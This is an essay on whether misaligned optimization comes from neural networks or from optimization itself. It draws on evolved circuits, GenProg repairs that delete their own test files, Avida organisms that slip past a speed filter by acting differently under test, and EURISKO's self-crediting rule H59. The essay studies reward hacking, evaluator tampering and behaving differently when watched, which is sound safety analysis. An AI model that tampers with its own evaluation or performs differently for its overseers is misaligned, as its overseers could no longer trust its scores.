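# Is misaligned optimization a property of neural networks or of optimization itself?

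## The question, and the parts of an optimizing system

Misaligned optimization occurs when an optimizer successfully pursues the wrong target. An optimizer is a process that searches a set of candidates, such as routes, circuit designs or the settings of a neural network, for one that does well on a score the engineers have supplied, called the objective. The objective may capture only part of the intended goal, which is what the engineers want.

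One small example of misaligned optimization involves electronic circuits and no neural network. Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. He had a computer breed circuits out of ten transistors on a reconfigurable board, measuring each circuit and keeping the better ones. Because random circuits almost never oscillate, he also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of his twenty runs produced real oscillators. But Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* also describes circuits that scored well yet did not oscillate stably when checked with an oscilloscope. They had apparently become radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby PCs that held steady for the two milliseconds the scoring took.

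Most worry about AI today concerns neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training and are hard to interpret. Replacing them with readable programs or logical planners would remove much of the danger if misaligned optimization is a property of networks. If it is a property of optimization itself, the replacements would have the same problem, though perhaps in a form that is easier to inspect.

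### A worry from 1960

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine could outdo its designer. His evidence was that checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He then imagined a similar learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's goals, the machine might win on points even if the country was destroyed. His peacetime example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

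Wiener advised making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave this advice for machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the machine has finished. He was less worried about a wrong purpose in a slow machine with an attentive operator.

Arthur Samuel wrote IBM's checkers program and described it in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, distinguishing it sharply from what he called the "Neural-Net Approach". The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum of board features. It learned by adjusting the weights and swapping features in and out. It could not adjust the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, which Samuel set by hand. He remarked that if the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away"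 checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away.

Samuel nevertheless thought Wiener's alarm misplaced. In *Science* that September, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rule. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't refute Wiener's point. The genies in Wiener's essay are dangerous because they are literal-minded, and a checkers program with a reversed sign can throw away its pieces without having a will. Two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and pointed to the good that computers had done. But how computers had turned out by 1981 is weak evidence of what a stronger optimizer would do with a badly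 chosen objective.

### Four parts that can change separately

Samuel's reversed sign is a useful example because it changes only one part of the program. A designer can vary four parts of any optimizing system in this way. The objective is the score. The search procedure proposes and compares candidates, and its search power is how far it can get into the high-scoring end of the candidates. The model class is the kind of thing being searched, such as networks, programs, rule sets, plans, tables or physical designs. Reach is the actions the system can take and the facts about the world available to it.

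Suppose a company uses a route finder for its delivery van. The company wants its parcels to arrive soon and its van to come back undamaged, but the programmer tells the finder to minimize distance. The two routes that matter are a ring road, which is 9 km long and takes 12 minutes, and a farm track, which is 6 km long, takes 40 minutes and strains the suspension. In the first version of this example, the finder checks every route on the map. Each candidate is a list of road segments, and the finder can only print one of these lists.

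| Part changed | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest distance, full search, lists of segments, printed route | Farm track |
| Objective | Shortest time | Ring road |
| Search procedure | Stops after a handful of tries | Ring road, unless one of the tries includes the track |
| Model class | A neural network that names a turn at each junction, trained to keep distance short | Farm track, if the training works |
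| Reach, narrowed | A map without farm tracks | Ring road |
| Reach, widened | Permission to edit the map | A map on which the trip is 0 km long |

Three of these changes can put the van on the ring road, but only the change of objective is a lasting fix. The other two stop working once somebody installs a better search or a fuller map. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Specification gaming* that a poor search algorithm may miss the intricate wrong solution that a good one finds, and so end up closer to what the designer meant. Better algorithms therefore make it more important to specify the task correctly.

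Replacing the list of segments with a neural network leaves the original fault in place and may add others. A trained network could take an odd turn at a junction unlike any in its training, and a dispatcher who wanted to know why would have no list of distances to check.

Reach is the easiest part to overlook, since designers often settle it without noticing. Layzell never decided to let his circuits use radio, but they could pick up signals from the PCs in his laboratory. Other circuits in the same line of work relied on the oscilloscope measuring them, and some stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the experimenters thought to include.

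A system's reach also determines how much harm it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contrasts systems that only make recommendations to people with systems that run industrial processes, where a human may be unable to correct a mistake in time. The route finder's same preference for short distances does little harm when a driver can read the printed route and reject it.

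The four parts interact. Some search procedures work only on certain model classes, and a richer model class gives a powerful search more to find. Separating the parts is still useful because it turns a vague question about "AI" into smaller ones about what happens when one part changes and the others stay fixed.

### What counts as misaligned

Write *C* for the set of candidates within reach, *U(c)* for the score that the objective assigns to a candidate *c*, and *V(c)* for how well *c* serves the intended goal. Suppose the optimizer returns a candidate *r*. The optimization is misaligned when three conditions hold together:

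- *V(r)* is too low for the designer to accept;
- *C* contains at least one candidate the designer would accept;
- *U(r)* is at least as high as the score of every acceptable candidate.

The farm track fits. The company would reject it, the ring road was available, and 6 km beats 9 km.

The last condition separates misalignment from a weak solution. A weak solution scores lower than some acceptable candidate, so more searching under the same objective can fix it. More searching would not fix the case of the van on the farm track. Real cases can involve both problems. A search may get stuck on a trick that scores well, but lower than the intended solution would. That failure comes partly from the objective, which rewards the trick, and partly from the search, which doesn't get past it. Victoria Krakovna's list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), is meant for clear hacks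 and leaves out merely suboptimal solutions, though she concedes that the category is somewhat vague.

An ordinary bug is a coding error with no particular connection to high scores. If the route finder crashes on Tuesdays, its search isn't steering it towards the crash. But a bug can become part of misaligned optimization when exploiting it raises the score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They attribute the underlying problem to the designer's false assumption about the physics, and note that a real traffic system could rest on similar assumptions about its own software.

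Deliberate misuse differs in another way, because the objective matches the intended goal and the fault lies in the goal itself. For example, a well-aligned route finder works as intended when it shows a burglar the quickest way out of town.

Misaligned optimization is narrower than what Amodei and colleagues call an accident, which is any unexpected harm from a system whose designer intended a different result. Their running example is an office cleaning robot. If it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet while learning to clean, that is an accident without a misaligned objective. The same robot illustrates the main kinds of misaligned optimization. If it earns reward for seeing no mess and covers the mess with something opaque, it scores high on the objective but fails the intended goal. This is specification gaming, or reward hacking when the objective is a reward. If it switches off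 its own camera, it has tampered with the mechanism that assigns the score, which is evaluator tampering. If it knocks over a vase because the direct path is quicker, the broken vase is a side effect, harm done on the way to a goal because the objective does not mention vases.

### Training, evolution and planning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps to produce an output. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program measures the network's error *L* on a batch of examples, uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, the weights *w* become *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η is a small step size and ∇*L* is the list of slopes. After many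 repetitions the network may perform well, although nobody has written down the rule it follows.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates. It scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, often mixes parts of two parents, and repeats with the offspring. The method needs only a score, so it can search over circuits, programs, antenna shapes or the weights of a neural network.

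A symbolic planner starts from an explicit description of the present state, the goal, and the available actions, including the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Some planners can prove that their plan is optimal according to that description. Symbolic planners need no training data, and a person can read their plans step by step.

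"Neural network" names a model class, while "evolution" and "gradient descent" (the weight-adjusting method above) name search procedures. Comparing "neural networks" with "evolution" therefore changes both the model class and the search procedure, or possibly neither.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, proposed in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process, such as network training or natural selection, can build a candidate, evaluate it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice counts. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and each action affects what it can do next. A selection process has an explicit set of options and an explicit score, whereas a controller's goal may not be represented anywhere inside it, so that an observer has to infer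 the goal from its behaviour. Demski describes the distinction as informal, and by the end wonders whether it separates kinds of system or only ways of analysing them.

A controller need not plan. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room by reacting to it. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by selection, generating many continuations and scoring them before it plays. Demski describes putting search inside a controller as the best known way to build a very powerful one. This also adds a source of error, because the program searches within a model of the world and its choices can be only as good as that model.

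A wrong goal can therefore enter at two levels. Training selects a network, which people then use as a controller. The network may be a set of reactions that happened to score well. It may also plan, and if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, researchers call it an inner optimizer or mesa-optimizer. The definition of misalignment then applies a second time, with the network's own objective in place of *U*. The difference between reacting and planning matters most after training, when a reactive controller keeps doing whatever scored well, while a planner can work out tricks for situations that no test covered. Demski thinks a reactive controller could still be severely misaligned without planning any betrayal.

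Samuel's checkers program already had both levels. During self-play, one copy of the program kept changing its weights while another held its own fixed for the whole game. When the changing copy won, the other copy adopted its weights. When the changing copy had lost several games, usually three, the program changed that copy's weights drastically. The program was therefore selecting among ways of judging a board, and within each game the weights guided a search through possible moves. A search that produces a planner thus dates back to at least 1959, and this one used no neural network.

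### Three candidate answers

One answer is that the danger comes from neural networks. Nobody writes their rules, few people can read them, and the networks may have picked up goals that no one asked for. If this is right, replacing them with another model class should make failures rarer or milder, even if the system's objective and reach stay the same.

A rival answer is that the danger comes from optimization of any kind. On this view, a wrong objective and enough search power will produce bad results whatever kind of candidate is being searched. Goodhart's law similarly holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If this view is right, evolved circuits, exact solvers and planners should fail in similar ways, and stronger search should make the results worse.

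Different parts of the system may also cause different failures. Specification gaming might come mainly from the objective and the search, while wrong goals in new situations might come from learning on limited data. Both might be hard to detect because networks are opaque. Amodei and colleagues sorted their problems along similar lines, distinguishing a wrong objective, a correct objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often, and failures of learning under a correct objective. They discussed only learning systems and thought similar issues were likely to arise in other kinds of AI, but did not test this.

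The evolved radio refutes the strictest version of the network answer, that only neural networks fail in this way. But networks might still make such failures more common, harder to notice or more damaging. Testing that would require changing only the model class while holding the objective, search power and reach fixed. Such comparisons are hard to find because people tend to choose neural networks for open-ended tasks, where objectives are hardest to write down and reach is often widest.

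## Evolved programs and designs that met the wrong target

Bird and Layzell published their radio result, but most researchers who evolved programs, robots or designs by computer shared such results only as funny stories among colleagues. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 of these stories from the people who ran the experiments. Some are pleasant surprises, in which evolution solved a problem the researchers had thought impossible. In others, a candidate did well on the fitness function, the field's name for the objective, but failed to do what the researcher wanted. Several of the clearest failures involved no neural network.

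### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. A user supplies the code and a set of tests, and GenProg scores each candidate repair by how many tests it passes. In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators value it mainly as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

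GenProg, which evolves repairs to software, sometimes produced programs that passed the tests without fixing the bug. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all its peers. Random edits to code had produced evaluator tampering. A third project capped the processor time a program could use, to guard against endless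 computation. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, told these stories and others in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). One was about a small web server that attackers could take over through its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The five tests of normal behaviour covered things like fetching the home page. GenProg removed support for POST requests altogether, which closed the hole and broke none of the five tests. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair, and adding more tests fixed the sorting program too.

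Weimer expressed the general limit as a formula in which a repair is only as good as the worse of the repair technique and the tests, so a better search cannot make up for poor tests. He also suggested asking, before the search begins, whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. He included the last case because it had happened with PHP. The software that ran PHP's tests and the software that connected it to GenProg interpreted an error code differently, so some crashes counted as passes, and GenProg produced a program that always crashed. These examples come from individual repairs, and separate studies measured how many of GenProg's patches were correct.

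### Designs that no expert would accept

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved lens systems for optical instruments. Their best design performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary optimizer had identified as probably the best. It met every formal specification, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix, though limiting the thickness would be the obvious one.

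William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. They used an evolutionary search to minimize the energy calculated by the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team questioned why the model allowed it. The physicists patched the model, and the team ran the search again. The new result also had very low energy but violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

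The lens design and the carbon simulation went wrong for different reasons. The lens designers left out a requirement that was too obvious to state, though nothing in the account suggests that the optical calculations were false. The carbon model gave false answers, but only for arrangements that nobody had thought to check. A model can be accurate for every arrangement a physicist would normally try and still be wrong about atoms piled on top of each other. A search for the lowest energy isn't limited to normal arrangements, so it can reach those where the model is wrong.

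Marc Schoenauer's team wanted to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate layout by a standard criterion from geology. The best layouts scored very well, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data could mistake for a solution.

In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land, and the search exploited a simulator's arithmetic. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the drums' brakes. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the candidates as program trees, which are formulas built from operations such as addition and multiplication. They calculated a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable, and the simulator then worked out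 what would happen to the aircraft. A program received penalties if the aircraft stopped in the wrong place or ran past 335 metres, if the pilot felt more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, or if the forces on the cable or the aircraft's hook exceeded their limits. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs called for a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no force on the cable, the hook or the pilot, so it gave no penalty. In a real landing, the same programs would have applied the full force.

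After Feldt fixed the simulator, the task proved as hard as expected. Feldt reports that the best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 simulated landings and the average program failed about 1,300. Those results do not include the exploit. Feldt does warn that the simulator must be free of errors because every candidate depends on it, which makes it "a single point of failure".

### The organisms that played dead

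Charles Ofria of Michigan State University had to change the test in his Avida experiment repeatedly before it did what he wanted. *Avida*, by Ofria and Wilke, describes the system as a platform for experiments with self-replicating computer programs. Each "organism" is a short list of instructions that copies itself, with occasional copying mistakes that serve as mutations. The system also feeds the organisms numbers. An organism that does something useful with them, such as adding two together, runs faster and so copies itself faster. Avida needs no written fitness function because faster copiers leave more descendants, so copying speed serves as the objective.

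Ofria was studying high mutation rates, under which a fast copier whose offspring are mostly broken can lose to a slower one whose offspring mostly still work. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* tested this on forty pairs of populations, with one population in each pair having four times as many mutations as the other. To study robustness to mutation alone, Ofria had to stop the organisms from getting faster.

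His first filter paused the system every time a mutation occurred, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This should have kept copying speeds from rising. They stayed level for a while, then started to go up.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce during the test, so the filter let them through. In the main population, where the numbers varied, they copied themselves faster than their parents had. In a slightly different account published earlier in Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, which would have removed their extra speed and so also got them through the filter.

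Ofria then randomized the test numbers, drawing them from the same distribution as the numbers in the main population, so the inputs could no longer be used to identify the test. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising.

The organisms that spread this time performed the useful tasks only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. For example, an organism could add its numbers only when the first was odd. If it did the task half the time, it had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test and surviving.

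A simplified calculation shows why this worked. Suppose the original organisms double in number every hour, and that doing a task every time would give two doublings an hour. A mutant that always did the task would fail the test. A mutant that did it half the time would have an even chance of passing, and would then average one and a half doublings an hour. After ten hours, an original organism would have 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, descendants, and a mutant that had passed would have 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The test deletes half of these inconsistent mutants, but they would still average sixteen times as many descendants as the original organisms. The test removes mutants only once, when the mutation occurs, while the extra speed compounds for as long as the descendants avoid further mutations and further tests.

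Ofria's final fix removed the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent, and the system deleted, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because the system now measured copying rates in the environment where the organisms evolved, so an organism could no longer avoid deletion by copying slowly only during the test.

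The filter and ordinary competition together produce organisms that seem to be hiding something, even if no organism knows about the test or wants to survive it. Mutations are random, so a few mutants will happen to be slow on the test numbers and fast on others. The filter deletes every mutant that is fast in the test. Mutants that are slow everywhere pass, but they leave few descendants. Only mutants that are slow in the test and fast outside it both pass the filter and spread, however rare they are at the start.

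Ofria described the organisms to Discover as if they had agreed to "play dead", but they were lists of instructions and had no plan. Behaving differently under test, as some language models do, is therefore not enough to show that a system intends to deceive anybody. The harm can be the same either way, since Ofria's filter would have been wrong about the organisms whether or not they intended to deceive.

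### Which cases involved a neural network

Some of the best-known stories in the collection did involve networks. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would walk or slither. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, some adding a somersault to get further. The fix was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. The trick depended mostly on body shape, so a creature without a network might have managed it too. But evolution shaped the bodies and networks together, so the case cannot count as evidence from a system without networks.

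A 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could select squares extremely far away and won many games by immediately playing one. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tried to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Every generation they reassigned at random which objects were edible, so that networks could not inherit the answer. The networks that did best had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had strictly alternated food and poison, so the networks only had to do the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. Randomizing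 the order solved the problem.

A team at the University of Freiburg later evolved players for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, for which researchers typically use deep networks with many weights. One player found a previously unknown bug that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly after the first level. The player used it to raise the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

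| Case | Candidates | Objective | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's empty list | Program code | Tests that the output is in order | No |
| GenProg's deleted files | Program code | Match with stored correct output | No |
| GenProg's sleeping programs | Program code | Tests, with a cap on processor time | No |
| Carbon atoms on one point | Positions of atoms | Low energy in a physics model | No |
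| Lens over 20 metres thick | Lens systems | Optical performance | No |
| Piles of underground rock | Layouts of rock layers | Fit to recorded echoes | No |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Program trees | Low penalties in a simulator | No |
| Ofria's organisms | Self-copying programs | Copying speed, after passing the filter | No |
| Sims's falling creatures | Bodies and their controllers | Average speed over the ground | Yes, small |
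| Tic-tac-toe memory bomb | Game players | Games won | Yes, small |
| Food and poison | Learning controllers | Food eaten and poison avoided | Yes, small |
| *Q\*bert* | Game players | Game score | Yes, typically deep |

The failures with neural networks look much like the failures without them. A network crashing an opponent's program is no stranger than a program without a network deleting the answer files. The food-and-poison networks relied on an accidental pattern in what the experimenters showed them, and so did Ofria's first evaders, which were plain lists of instructions. The first eight cases, like the evolved radio, involved no neural network.

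The table provides less evidence about the search procedure. Every case in it came from evolution, so the candidates vary far more than the search method does. The cases don't show whether the problem comes from something peculiar to evolution, such as its reliance on random changes.

### How far to trust the stories

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. People submitted stories because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researcher wanted. The collection therefore shows that such failures happen to competent people and in many kinds of system, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

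Some suspicious results turned out to be correct. Babak Hodjat used evolution to find rules for forwarding the right input signal, a standard problem. The winning solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so the experimenters expected to find a bug. They tested it on every possible case, and it was correct every time. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the system evaluated them.

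There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers tend to see a faulty fitness function as their own mistake, fix it, and report only the experiment that finally worked. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that the field may underestimate reward hacking for this reason. The rate of failure can't be estimated from collections of vivid stories, which make it look common, or from the published literature, which makes it look rare. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often evolution surprises them, though their answers would rely on memory.

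The individual stories also vary in how well other records support them. Weimer described the GenProg cases first-hand in his slides, seven years before the collection came out in its final form. The first stage of Ofria's story was in print by 2005 in the *Discover* article, but the randomized test and the final fix appear only in the later account. Ofria is the source of both versions. The story is plausible given how the filter worked, and anyone with a copy of Avida could try to repeat it.

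### Patching the objective

In most of these stories, the researcher sees an obviously wrong result, patches the fitness function or the simulator, and runs the search again. Lehman observes that practitioners often solve reward hacking this way, although one patch may lead to another exploit. For example, Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures, long poles with heavy heads, scored almost ten times better than before by toppling over and swinging their feet into the air.

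Researchers can patch an exploit only if somebody notices that a high score is false, and more effective exploits produce higher scores. Krcah discovered his creatures' exploit only by watching them, because the scores alone looked like success. Schoenauer's team needed an expert in seismic data to spot the problem. Ofria could catch the evaders only because he was also recording copying speeds outside the test. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to inspect their simulated solutions regularly and to look for ways their own set-ups could be exploited.

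Patching also depends on failures doing little harm. Lehman points out that a bad fitness function in a simulation may waste little more than time and computation. Simulated robots usually move around an enclosure that holds only walls and the objects the task requires. They have nothing valuable to break, so a fitness function that ignores side effects will seem adequate until the robot enters a furnished room. Some researchers evolve robots in the physical world from the start, which avoids simulator errors but also removes the protection of simulation. The first fitness function must then be safe enough to run around people and equipment, even though first attempts go wrong most often. Lehman suggests having people choose which candidates breed instead of using a fixed formula, but people tire of the job quickly.

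GenProg's experiments were less contained than a simulation because the evolved programs ran on ordinary computers. Weimer lists some that shut down the process that had launched them, and others that sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose cloud service the team was using, warned the team that it looked like a spammer. The emails were accidents of random code that could affect systems outside the experiment. Nothing in Weimer's account suggests that they improved a program's score, and stricter tests might not have prevented them.

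An evolved formula for scoring loan applicants would have neither safeguard. Lehman uses this example to show that accuracy on past data is only a stand-in for what a lender should want, which includes obeying the law. The formula might rely on an applicant's race and still predict repayment well. The lender would see accurate predictions and have no reason to check how the formula made them, and by the time somebody did, the lender would already have turned people down.

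## Rule-based programs, planners and exact solvers

Since the 1950s, programmers have built methods that follow explicit rules or prove their answers, without using neural networks. Some of these methods have failed in ways similar to evolution, so evolution's failures might not come from its random variation.

### EURISKO and rule H59

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote the program EURISKO to discover new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and games. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program kept its knowledge in small records with named slots. One record might describe a kind of number and another a weapon. Others held heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try a more general version of it". Because heuristics were records too, EURISKO could apply them to each other and so invent new ones.

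Each record had a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which EURISKO adjusted with experience. In a war game, energy guns started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Heuristics gained Worth when they proved useful, and other things being equal, EURISKO selected those with higher Worth to run. Each record also listed what had created it, so the program could trace a good idea back to the heuristic that produced it.

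H59 was one of the first heuristics EURISKO invented, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he couldn't see why it was so good. He had to watch it run to find out that whenever a conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The optimizer here was EURISKO, the candidates were heuristics, and the objective was Worth. Lenat wanted rules that lead to discoveries. H59 discovered nothing, but it scored almost as high as the scale allowed by writing its own name in the records from which EURISKO assigned credit. This is evaluator tampering, as when the evolved program deleted the files holding the correct answers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on interviews with Lenat, says the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". But nothing in either account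 suggests that H59 represented Lenat, the scoring system or the idea of cheating.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they would have had access to any safeguard he wrote there. He doesn't report that a heuristic ever dismantled one. He eventually solved the problem with a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

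The protected layer limited what the program could modify and left its objective unchanged. This is a sensible repair for tampering, but it does not make Worth a better measure of usefulness. Lenat's account of the energy guns includes a case of misplaced credit that no protected layer would catch. The guns lost battles mainly because of armour, but EURISKO derived the rule that weapons unable to hit anything at long range are a poor buy, which happened to be good advice anyway.

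EURISKO's full access to its own code also caused trouble that had little to do with high scores. One new heuristic was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That heuristic happened to be among the first EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem. When Lenat gave the program knowledge of Lisp, the language it was written in, it discovered the concept of an atom, one of Lisp's basic units of data. It could then wreck its own working environment by overwriting part of what Lisp stores with each atom, and Lenat found this hard to stop. These failures are more like the spam that GenProg's random programs sent than like H59, because the damage didn't raise any score.

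H59 is also relevant to the hope that readable systems will be safe. The language Lenat designed for heuristics split each one into pieces of code averaging about three lines, with a labelled slot for each kind of condition or action. Although Lenat had written the program and could read the rule, he still had to watch it run to understand what it did. He could then describe its behaviour exactly in a sentence, which people usually can't do for a trained network.

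### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO became better known for winning a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the game Traveller, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 design parameters, and a fleet could include up to 100 ships. The game's designers had analysed it with linear programming, an exact method for finding the best option when the score and the limits are all weighted sums. They concluded that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, and most entrants in 1981 brought similar fleets.

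EURISKO brought 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced the enemy from 20 ships to 15 and EURISKO from 96 to 81. After the second exchange, the enemy had 11 ships and EURISKO had 70. After the fourth, the enemy had 1 and EURISKO had 46. The fleet also included a tiny, agile, unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO had found this idea when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and the enemy kept missing it. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave this ship in front, withdraw and repair all the others, and then start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

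Some of the designs depended on details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could still fight at full strength.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things. EURISKO won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and had no armour. According to Johnson, the organizers then asked Lenat not to come back and told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

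The fleets achieved Lenat's goal of winning the tournament, and they did so under the published rules, though a crew of 101 looks like specification gaming and Lenat himself calls such finds loopholes with little application to real ships. Their score therefore matched his goal, whereas H59 scored 999 and gave him nothing he wanted. The fleets also could not tamper with the scoring, because a referee and an opponent decided each battle by rules that EURISKO could not edit.

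Whether EURISKO's optimization was misaligned depends on whose goal is considered. The organizers wanted a contest that rewarded sensible-looking fleets, so for them the 1981 rules were a faulty objective that they had to patch. A navy that built real ships from EURISKO's designs would have been even worse off, because the crews were sized to suit a rounding rule. Lenat also steered the program by reviewing its results after every 12 hours or so of running, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win and the program with 40%, though he says that all the innovative designs came from EURISKO.

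### Plans that reach the goal and wreck something else

EURISKO still relied on trial and error, but a symbolic planner can work out its whole plan in advance from the goal and each action's preconditions (what the action requires) and effects. If the goal doesn't mention a fact, the planner isn't required to preserve it.

Suppose a disk is 95% full and a user tells a planner to get it below 90%. Three files matter:

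| File | Share of the disk | Copy on tape? |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 8% | No |
| Old logs | 3% | Yes |
| Photos | 4% | Yes |

The planner has two actions, *delete* and *archive*, and both have the precondition that the file is on the disk. *Delete* removes the file and frees its space, and *archive* puts a copy of the file on tape. Deleting the logs and the photos would bring the disk down to 88% in two steps, while deleting the thesis would bring it down to 87% in one. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will delete the thesis, and it can prove that no shorter plan exists, because doing nothing leaves the disk at 95%.

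The planner's description of the world includes the fact that the thesis has no copy on tape. But neither the goal nor the preconditions of *delete* include that fact, and it doesn't affect the length of the plan.

The numbers and the scenario behind them are made up. The scenario, in which a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents, comes from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). The paper also describes a hypothetical robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

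Real planners have also produced bad plans, though the best-known ones did so for characters in stories. James Meehan wrote TALE-SPIN at Yale in 1975 and 1976 to generate stories about talking animals. The program gave its characters goals, such as eating honey, and planned how each would pursue them, by asking, bargaining or making threats if necessary. Meehan recalled in *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2006) that he posted stories that went wrong on the corridor walls for everyone's amusement, and he gave these "mis-spun tales" a chapter of his dissertation.

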